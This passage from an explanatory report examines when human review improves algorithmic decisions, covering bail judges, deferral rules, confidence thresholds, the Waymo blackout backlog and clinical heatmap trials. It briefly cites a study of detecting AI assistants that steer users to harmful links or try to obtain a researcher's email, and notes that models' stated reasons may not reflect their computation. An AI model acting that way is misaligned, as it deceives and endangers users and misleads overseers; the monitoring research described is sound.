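| Unaided, replacing Gemini | 36% | 22% | 1.6 | 1.7 | −1.0 points |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 22% | 11% | 2.0 | 1.7 | +1.1 points |

Committees that had help agreed with the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. With Gemini's subtasks, false overrides fell by more than corrections did, so accuracy rose even though the committees caught fewer of the model's errors. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would have missed this drop. The comparison has limits, because the researchers did not assign the conditions at random and the help people saw could differ from the model answer used for scoring.

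Real recommendations can influence reviewers too. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases.

A reviewer can also make a mistake by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 10 percent of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a positive blood test multiplies the odds by six. The odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, or a probability of 40 percent. If an algorithm's warning is based on the same blood test, the warning adds no new evidence. A doctor who treats it as separate evidence will multiply the odds by six again and arrive at 80 percent.

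Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out the consequences of this mistake in theory. When the person and the algorithm share little evidence, seeing the algorithm's recommendation improves the person's decisions. With moderate overlap, only a strong algorithm improves them, and a weak one makes them worse. With heavy overlap, either the person alone or the algorithm alone always does better than the two together.

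### How sure a reviewer has to be

Telling reviewers to override an algorithm only when they are confident can lead to more errors than relying on either the reviewer or the algorithm alone. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) assumed that each party states accurate probabilities, so that when a doctor is 70 percent sure of a disease, 70 percent of those patients have it. They proved that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will do worse in some situations than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

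Suppose a doctor is 95 percent sure in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 950 of them. The algorithm might agree with the doctor in those 950 cases and disagree only in the other 50. The doctor would then be wrong every time they overrode the algorithm, even though their confidence was accurate across all 1,000 cases.

The theorem's one exception is a reviewer who is completely and rightly certain, such as someone who knows about the broken leg in Meehl's example. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide and asking the other to correct only obvious mistakes.

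The theorem covers the worst case and does not measure how often such situations occur. To rule them out, an organisation needs either independent judgments, which it can rarely guarantee, or records of what both parties predicted and what then happened. Those records would show which party tends to be right when the two disagree.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied a person who does not know how good the algorithm is. If the algorithm and the person tend to err in opposite directions, giving the algorithm a little weight is sure to help, provided its predictions have a known minimum connection with the truth. If both tend to err in the same direction, a guaranteed benefit requires a better algorithm or a less accurate person. In data on forecasting and social science, people and language models tended to err in the same direction. Asking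 the model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

### What experiments find on average

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and in more than 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision.

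People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. A study that compares doctors with and without an algorithm can therefore report a large benefit even if the algorithm would have done better without the doctors.

The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. The override formula partly explains this difference, since a more accurate algorithm leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct recommendations that people can wrongly override.

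The reviewers' skill also matters. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73 percent accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds, so reviewers needed the same ratio of 2.7 in both tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors to reach 90 percent accuracy on birds. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

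In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* limited to generative AI, such as language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure is based on only 171 results from 54 experiments, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

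In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this may reflect other differences between the experiments. The update excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is still more relevant to the risk scores used in courts and welfare offices.

### Judges who override a risk score

Experiments often use volunteers and invented stakes, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 real bail decisions made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of the release recommendations and 54 percent of the detention recommendations.

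These rates do not show whether the overrides were wise, because a judge may agree with the algorithm about who is risky but prefer to release more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

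Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the records of lenient judges, who had released almost everyone below a given score, to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Across all judges, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 69 percent of the judges did worse than random selection. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everybody had been released.

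The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. The judges who seemed most skilled overrode it about as often as the rest, so their advantage did not come from deferring to it more often. In a survey, these judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used. The less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

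Less skilled judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the next few work periods, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

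The judges generally decided from a short report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The Allegheny call workers, who partly made up for faulty scores, had the original records and time to read them. The bail result is therefore better evidence about quick review of a summary than about careful investigation.

Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main results. A related paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. Public pressure reduced their overrides without making their decisions noticeably more accurate. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, concludes that algorithmic aids have had little or no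 effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Rare failures and ordinary averages

Many institutions keep a reviewer for exceptional cases, and they can fairly object that these averages come mostly from ordinary cases. Some experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis measured accuracy on as few as 15 images, and others on as many as 500. If a disastrous error occurs once in 1,000 cases, even a set of 500 will probably contain none. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that human review may be desirable where it reduces rare and very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

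The bail study partly answers the objection. When Angelova and colleagues weighted misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm, and the results were similar for violent crime alone. But they used the lowest available cost for each type of offence, such as that of an assault rather than a murder, so their weighting provides little evidence about the very worst outcomes.

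Reviewers do not necessarily catch the failures that averages miss. On the questions about AI agents' plans, Shi and colleagues found that unaided committees correctly judged 89.7 percent of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2 percent for committees with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9 percent for those with Gemini's subtasks. The helped committees were better at recognising safe plans, so an average over safe and unsafe plans would partly hide the increase in missed dangers.

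Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar imbalance on questions where a language model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The participants were not experts, and specialists might be better at spotting errors in a familiar field.

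Whether a person can catch a rare failure depends on its cause. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, give the example of wrist X-ray software trained on patients of mixed ages, which can wrongly flag many healthy children because their bones still have growth plates. A radiologist who recognises a growth plate can reject such an alarm with near certainty, which is the kind of override that Peng and colleagues consider safe. When a family record misleads both the algorithm and the caseworker, the caseworker has no such basis for an override, even if the mistake is very harmful.

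An institution that justifies review as protection against a disaster therefore needs to know how often its reviewers catch the errors that would cause that particular disaster. Ben caught 8 of the 10 fatal errors, and his review added 17 ordinary errors for each death it prevented. If he had caught only one fatal error and his other rates had stayed the same, his review would have added 135 ordinary errors for each death prevented.

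## Choosing which cases a person reviews

Ben reduced the total number of errors when he reviewed only the failing site, but when he reviewed every case, the errors he introduced elsewhere offset his corrections there. In practice, it is hard to find such cases before anyone knows which recommendations are wrong. Deferral means passing a case from the algorithm to a person according to a set rule, and organisations can choose among several rules or combine them.

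| Method | A case goes to a person if | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Always | Those that hurried reviewers overlook |
| Confidence threshold | The model's confidence is below a set level | Confident errors |
| Learned deferral | Past cases suggest that the person is more likely to be right | Errors that look like successes in the records |
| Unfamiliar-input flag | Its inputs differ from the training data | Errors in ordinary-looking cases |
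| Mandatory review | It belongs to a listed high-stakes category | Errors outside the list |
| Random sample | A random draw picks it | Most errors, because the sample is small |

### Full review against selective review

Suppose an algorithm handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. In the cases they review, reviewers catch 60 percent of the algorithm's errors and wrongly override 4 percent of its correct decisions. The 1,500 cases in which the algorithm is least confident contain 300 of the errors.

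| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| All 10,000 | 300 | 380 | 580 |
| 1,500 chosen at random | 45 | 57 | 512 |
| 1,500 with the lowest confidence | 180 | 48 | 368 |

Reviewing every case corrects the most errors but leaves more errors than no review, because reviewers also see 9,500 correct recommendations and wrongly override some of them. By the override formula, reviewing every case reduces errors only if the reviewers' detection rate is more than 19 times their false override rate. For the 1,500 lowest-confidence cases, it only needs to be more than 4 times that rate.

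Selective review also saves time. At five minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 cases takes about 833 hours, while reviewing 1,500 takes 125. An organisation could use some of the saved time to let reviewers open the original records.

Reviewing every case can still make sense when there are few cases or the errors are very harmful. The Colorado teams in Grimon and Mills's trial discussed every report, and the score helped them.

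### Setting a confidence threshold

A model's confidence is usually the probability it assigns to its own answer. Language models can also output a confidence percentage when prompted. When a recommendation depends on a cut-off, such as admitting patients to hospital if their predicted risk of death is above 15 percent, the distance between the prediction and the cut-off indicates confidence.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, set out a procedure for choosing the threshold:

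1. Run the model on past cases with known answers, and record its confidence in each case and whether it was right.
2. For each possible threshold, work out the share of cases at or above it (c) and the model's accuracy in those cases (a).
3. Measure or assume the share of deferred cases that people will get right (h).
4. Calculate the accuracy of the whole arrangement, c × a + (1 − c) × h.
5. Among the thresholds that reach the target accuracy, pick the one that sends the fewest cases to people.
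6. Fix that threshold and test it on new cases. If it fails, any revised threshold needs another fresh set.

In the example above, the model decides 85 percent of the cases and gets 97.6 percent of them right. Reviewers decide the other 15 percent and get 88.8 percent right. Overall accuracy is 0.85 × 97.6 + 0.15 × 88.8, or about 96.3 percent, which matches the 368 remaining errors.

The sixth step matters because a threshold that barely reaches the target on old data often does so by luck. Chatrath and colleagues therefore aimed five points above the target when choosing thresholds, and required the lower end of a confidence interval on the new cases to clear the target. With the five-point margin, 95 percent of the thresholds they tried passed, compared with 46 percent without it.

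### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Chatrath and colleagues applied this procedure to 16 AI systems that audited hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered 750 such questions and gave a confidence level for each answer. The researchers used half the cases to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. The target accuracy was 76 percent.

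| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review than Sonnet 5 because its confidence predicted its errors less well. Sonnet 5's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.681, compared with 0.601 for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 systems, this AUC had almost no correlation with accuracy. *Introducing READY*, a summary by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu for the company Scale AI, therefore describes accuracy and knowing when to escalate as different skills.

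However, no person reviewed any of these cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of the deferred cases right, whichever cases those were. Because of this assumption, no threshold in the study could raise overall accuracy above 90 percent.

The comparison between the two systems also depends on where the available thresholds fall. Some systems reported only a few different confidence levels, so a small change in the threshold moved many cases into or out of human review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and could meet the requirement only by sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better, but Qwen sent 61.9 percent of cases to people and MiniMax sent 33.9 percent. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. An organisation comparing systems should therefore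 look at several targets before it budgets for reviewers.

### The cases people receive are hard ones

A threshold gives people the questions that are hard for the model, which are often hard for people too. In a May 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, people working alone were right 43.5 percent of the time across 952 test questions, but only 28.4 percent of the time on the 122 questions where the model, GPT-5-mini, had the lowest confidence for each type of task. If hospital reviewers showed a similar drop, 90 percent would be a very generous assumption.

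Other participants saw the model's two most likely answers to these questions. They adopted a suggestion 77 percent of the time when the model's own answer was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong.

Some of those adopted suggestions were correct, because the second candidate could be right when the model's main answer was wrong. Participants who adopted a suggestion in these cases were right 22 percent of the time, compared with 28.9 percent for those who rejected the suggestions. Incorrect adopted suggestions therefore made up about 48 percent of all responses to the questions the model got wrong.

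This shows that sending a doubtful case to a person, or at least to a non-expert, doesn't guarantee an independent check, even when it was sent because the model's confidence was low. It doesn't show that the suggestions made people less accurate, since unaided participants did no better on the questions the model got wrong.

### Confident errors never reach a reviewer

In the 10,000-case example, 200 errors remain among the 8,500 cases above the threshold. Better reviewers cannot correct them, because nobody reviews those cases.

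A wrong feature is especially likely to cause errors of this kind, because the feature that makes a prediction wrong can also move it out of the range that a person reviews. Suppose a hospital sends pneumonia patients home if their predicted risk of death is below 15 percent, and asks a doctor to check any prediction between 10 and 20 percent. Without the asthma pattern, one patient's predicted risk would be 14 percent, so a doctor would see the case. If the model subtracts 0.7 from the patient's total score for asthma, the predicted risk falls to about 7.5 percent, and the patient goes home without a doctor checking the prediction.

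A model's confidence reflects how strongly the patterns in its training data favour an answer. If one of those patterns is misleading, the model can be very confident for a bad reason.

Confident errors were common in the hospital audits too. By our calculation from the published figures, about 16 percent of Sonnet 5's answers above the threshold were wrong, as were about 22 percent of GPT-5.4's. In every 100 audits, reviewers would never have seen about 11 wrong answers from Sonnet 5 and about 13 from GPT-5.4. Chatrath and colleagues did not examine whether wrong features caused these errors.

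Sometimes a model's confidence doesn't help in choosing which cases a person should review. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini whether the AI assistants in 306 conversations were behaving suspiciously, for instance by steering a user towards a harmful link. They tried 19 ways of measuring the model's confidence and 20 statistically adjusted versions. All had an AUC of about 0.5, so choosing cases by confidence would have been no better than choosing at random. On one set of conversations, the model's confidence stayed high even though about 40 percent of its answers were wrong.

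Calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match its average accuracy, doesn't solve this problem. A model that is right in 77 percent of cases and assigns 77 percent confidence to every case is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers.

### Learning from the person's errors as well

A confidence threshold ignores whether the person would do any better. Suppose an algorithm handles 1,000 routine cases and 1,000 unusual ones.

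| | Algorithm's accuracy | Person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual cases | 80% | 70% |
| Routine cases | 90% | 97% |

A threshold of 85 percent sends the unusual cases to the person, which raises total errors from 300 to 400. Sending the routine cases instead would cut the total to 230.

Learned deferral trains the rule on both parties' records so that it can find the better split. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). In its simplest form, training looks for the rule with the lowest average of

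(1 − r) × [model wrong] + r × ([person wrong] + k)

Here r is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if it does not. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The constant k is the number of extra errors the organisation would accept to avoid one review, so k = 0.02 means it would accept one extra error to avoid 50 reviews.

If reviews cost nothing, the best rule is to defer whenever

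P(person right | x) > P(model right | x)

where x stands for everything the rule knows about the case. If they do cost something, the person's probability has to be higher by at least k.

Training a neural network on this objective directly is hard, because a small adjustment to the network usually changes no decision and so gives no hint of which way to adjust next. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), replaced it with a smooth one. Their network divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers and one extra option, "defer". For each training case, the penalty is

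−log(weight on the right answer) − [person right] × log(weight on "defer")

The first term pushes weight towards the right answer. The second pushes weight towards deferral in the kinds of cases that the person gets right. Suppose that, for one kind of case, the answer is "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent, and the person is right 80 percent of the time. The average penalty is lowest when the weights on "yes", "no" and "defer" are in the proportions 70 : 30 : 80, or about 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Defer" has the largest weight, which agrees with the best rule.

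Xu and colleagues tested simpler methods of this kind in 2026. They used part of their data to choose the thresholds for the model's and the people's confidence that gave the highest combined accuracy. On the 952 test questions, the best rules raised accuracy from the model's own 68.9 percent to 69.3 percent, or about four more correct answers. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

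People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so there was in principle more to gain, but confidence could not identify those questions. The type of question might have identified them better. In one set of conversations, people caught assistants that were trying to get a researcher's email address, which the model missed, while the model caught suspicious links that people missed. A learned rule with access to the content could use that difference, though the researchers noticed it only by reading the errors afterwards, and only in a small number of cases.

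Learned deferral needs past cases with both the person's decision and the true outcome, which many organisations don't have. It can also go wrong if the recorded outcomes are misleading. In the pneumonia records, most asthmatics survived, so the model's low risk predictions look right and a doctor who insisted on a hospital bed looks overcautious. A rule trained on those records would learn not to send asthmatics' cases to the doctor. Learned deferral is more likely to catch a local failure, because it can learn to defer a particular clinic's cases if the training data includes that clinic and shows the model's errors there.

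### Flags for unfamiliar inputs

A new clinic will not be in the training data, so an organisation can measure how far each new case lies from the training cases. One simple method is to find the most similar training cases, calculate the average distance to them, and flag the new case for review if that distance is greater than it was for, say, 99 percent of earlier cases.

*How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors* (Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, 2025) combines error flags with ways to examine the flagged case. The reviewer can check whether and how the input is an outlier, or see similar past cases that the model got wrong. An outlier may be a measurement error, such as a mistyped blood pressure, which calls for a corrected entry, or it may be a sign that the training data left out patients like this one, which calls for new training data.

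Their trial on handwritten digits shows roughly how well an error flag can work on an easy task. The recognition model was 97 percent accurate on 1,000 images, and the detector, which drew on activity inside the network, flagged 2.6 percent of them. From these figures and the detector's reported overall score, we estimate that it caught about 14 of roughly 30 errors and raised about 12 false alarms. Reviewers who checked only the flagged images would find errors in about half of them and miss about half of all the errors.

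Flags for unfamiliar inputs work well for local failures that change the data, such as a new X-ray machine or a form in another language. They do little to catch errors caused by a wrong feature, because the training data contained plenty of asthmatics and another one looks familiar. The flags also miss local failures in which the inputs stay the same but their meaning changes. Asthmatics at a small hospital with no intensive care unit look just like those in the training data, but they will not receive the treatment that made asthma look safe.

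### Mandatory review of high-stakes cases

A person should check decisions that would cause serious harm if wrong, however confident the model is. An accuracy target counts all errors equally, so Chatrath and colleagues let an organisation add a separate limit on severe failures.

The list of high-stakes cases has to be based on facts that don't come from the model. Allegheny's automatic flag depended on the removal score, so it could protect a child only if the score was right. A rule that requires review of every patient with a high predicted risk would miss the asthmatic with a predicted risk of 7.5 percent. A better rule might cover everyone with a serious lung condition whom the algorithm would send home. Colorado's legal duty to investigate any allegation of sexual abuse works this way, since it applies whatever the family's score.

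Such a list can catch confident errors caused by a wrong feature that nobody has discovered, if the cases fall in a listed category. But if the organisation is tempted to keep adding categories until the list covers half of all cases, it is close to full review again, with reviewers short of time and facing many correct recommendations that they could reverse by mistake.

### Sampling the cases that nobody flagged

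A random sample can reveal errors that nobody expected because, unlike every method so far, it does not rely on somebody's idea of where errors occur.

Of the 8,500 cases above the threshold in the worked example, 200 are wrong. A random sample of 170, or 2 percent, will contain about four of them. With a detection rate of 60 percent, reviewers will correct two or three, which makes almost no difference to the total. But the chance that they find at least one is

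1 − (1 − 0.6 × 200/8,500)^170 ≈ 91 percent

One confirmed error can lead to the discovery of many more. If reviewers find an asthmatic patient whom the model wrongly recommended sending home with high confidence, the hospital can search its records for other asthmatics who got the same recommendation. This requires reviewers to record why they think a recommendation is wrong, and someone to compare their notes.

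If the reviewers found no errors in the 170 sampled cases, there could still be about 250 among the 8,500, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At a false override rate of 4 percent, the reviewers would also reverse about seven correct recommendations in the sample. Since the sample is mainly meant to show how well the algorithm works, a second person could confirm each override before it takes effect.

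Drawing a fixed number of cases from each site makes local failures easier to find. Suppose all 200 confident errors come from a clinic that supplied 400 of the 8,500 cases. A simple random sample of 170 would include only about eight of the clinic's cases. A sample of 40 from the clinic would contain about 20 errors, of which reviewers would find about 12, and a dozen errors from one clinic are hard to dismiss as bad luck. (Seeded errors, cases with a known wrong output, serve a different purpose, which is to test the reviewers.)

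### When one failure floods the reviewers

Deferral can work well for months and then suddenly send reviewers more cases than they can handle. Suppose ten reviewers spend five minutes on each X-ray, so they can handle 120 an hour, and the model normally defers 60 an hour. Then a large clinic installs a new machine, the model's confidence drops on all its images, and deferrals rise to 300 an hour. After one hour, 180 images are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait 90 minutes, even if it is an urgent case from another site. To keep up, the reviewers would have to cut their time to two minutes an image.

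Waymo's driverless taxis encountered this problem in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, reported that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but acknowledged a spike in requests and a backlog that added to congestion.

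In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission the next month, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals were out by noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., their requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and remote workers replied more slowly. The vehicles wait for an answer, so some stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

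The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The area had 829 vehicles, so some must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says that ordinary traffic and other causes account for some of the stops, and that more than 96 percent of all the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself.

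The delays still had serious effects. SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026 reports that at least three vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller waited 53 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

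Waymo says that it designed confirmation requests for its earlier, smaller fleet and that they had worked in smaller outages. An average day would not have revealed the weakness, because the requests became unmanageable only when many vehicles met the same problem at once. At the hearing, the company declined to say how many remote workers it had per vehicle, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge it could have handled.

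Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which lets staff respond sooner. The company can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the vehicles more context, so they send fewer requests and the software makes more decisions without human confirmation. This is reasonable if the confirmations rarely changed what a vehicle did. If they often prevented a mistake, the change reduces delays but lets more errors go unchecked.

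Other organisations can estimate their exposure by working out how many cases reviewers would receive if the algorithm failed at their largest site. When many similar cases arrive together, reviewers can examine a few and then suspend the algorithm at that site instead of working through the whole queue. The organisation also has to decide in advance what happens to a case while it waits for review. Stopping to wait may seem cautious for a single taxi at a quiet junction, but it is dangerous if the taxi blocks a fire engine. A hospital might keep a patient in bed, and a benefits office might continue payments, until someone reviews the case.

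## Showing reviewers when an algorithm uses the wrong features

The information on a reviewer's screen affects whether they can find an error. For example, if the screen listed asthma as the main reason for a low predicted risk, a doctor might object, as the doctors in the 1990s did.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. This works only if the explanation describes the model's computation correctly, and the reviewer recognises when the model's reasons are bad and then disregards the output.

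### How software produces an explanation

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* distinguishes models that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree, from opaque models that need a second method to explain them afterwards. In a readable model, the computation is the explanation. For example, people can see how many points age and fever add to a pneumonia patient's total.

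For opaque models that use ordinary records, the second method usually gives each input a score. *Artificial Intelligence for Early Detection and Prediction of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* describes the two best-known ways to do this, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the opaque model's predictions for cases similar to the one being explained. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs by averaging the change each input makes over the different orders in which the inputs could be added.

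Suppose a model predicts a 10 percent risk for an average patient. Adding this patient's age alone raises the risk to 14 percent, adding the blood pressure alone raises it to 12 percent, and adding both raises it to 24 percent. If age is added first, it adds 4 points and blood pressure adds 10. If blood pressure is added first, it adds 2 points and age adds 12. Averaging over the two orders gives 8 points for age and 6 for blood pressure, which add up to the 14-point rise. But a reviewer who sees only these two scores can't tell that 8 of the 14 points appear only when both inputs are present.

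Feature scores also don't show why an input predicts the outcome. "Asthma: −6 points" could be accurate, but the doctor would still have to know that intensive care produced the pattern. And the list can't include a fact that was never an input, however important.

Heatmaps apply a similar idea to images. The simplest method described in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the most influential pixels. A variant called SmoothGrad repeats the calculation on 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added, and averages the results.

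A heatmap shows which parts of an image affected the output, but not what the model computed from them. A bright patch on a collarbone could reflect a fracture, the bone's density or a metal token on top of it. Even a bright patch on the lung, which looks more reassuring, may mean the model responded to the sharpness of the image there.

Language models can give their reasons in readable text, but that text may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that a clinical model may use a shortcut and then produce a plausible explanation. It might correctly cite a patient's youth and normal blood pressure as reasons death is unlikely, even though the patient's asthma changed the model's answer. Getting the same answer again doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the model may be using the same one each time.

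The quality of explanations, like the accuracy of predictions, can vary between groups. In 2023, *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that rates surgeons' skill. The system's explanations for its ratings of needle handling scored 0.54 for reliability in operations on smaller prostates and 0.47 on larger ones, where 1 is perfect.

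### Heatmaps that pointed at the bones

In a randomised trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how clinicians respond to an algorithm's bad reasons for a diagnosis. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took an online survey with nine vignettes of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

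According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes had no AI prediction, the next six had one, and the last had advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from models the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate, and three came from models they had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan explains that the researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia.

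A random half of the clinicians saw heatmaps with their six predictions. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in each condition.

| What clinicians saw | Correct judgments | Change from no prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 73.0% | |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
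| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

With a biased model, the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, and even that could be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so even at the upper end, more than a third of the loss would remain. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from commission errors, in which clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have.

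Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models' heatmaps focused completely on areas unrelated to the condition, and that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice. On one patient's X-ray, the heatmap for pneumonia marked the collarbones, chest bones and spine, but not the lungs.

### Why the obvious heatmaps did not restore accuracy

The trial did not test why the heatmaps failed, but its details suggest some reasons. When a heatmap marks the collarbone, a clinician has to work out that bone density is a clue to age and that the model used age in place of signs of disease. A clinician who doesn't make that connection may assume that the heatmap is imprecise, or that the software can detect something people cannot see.

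AuntMinnie reports that 66.7 percent of the clinicians were also unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so they had no reason to look for this fault. The participants treated hospital patients and were not imaging specialists, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the heatmaps better.

People may also see an irrelevant feature and not count it against the model. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 lay people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near a railway were in danger. To explain each decision, the screen showed five other images that supposedly activated the AI in the same way. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI appeared to be using the background, which was irrelevant to the danger; if the backgrounds varied, it appeared to be ignoring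 them.

Participants gave the AI 60.1 points out of 100 when the images kept the person's distance from the tracks the same and 48.5 when the distance varied, which is sensible because distance matters. They gave it 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 59 participants, 14 clearly preferred identical backgrounds and only 5 clearly preferred varied ones, even though an instruction video had told them that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images.

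These participants were not railway experts, and they knew far less about trespassing than clinicians know about lungs. Jabbour's trial also used an online survey, so the clinicians had no patient to examine. However, clinicians might do worse on a busy ward, where they would have less time to interpret a heatmap.

Later research has not overturned the trial's result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and feature scores improved clinicians' opinions of a tool more clearly than they improved decisions. In several studies, explanations based on similar past cases or named medical concepts seemed to do better than these for both opinions and decisions, but the researchers consider the evidence as a whole methodologically fragile.

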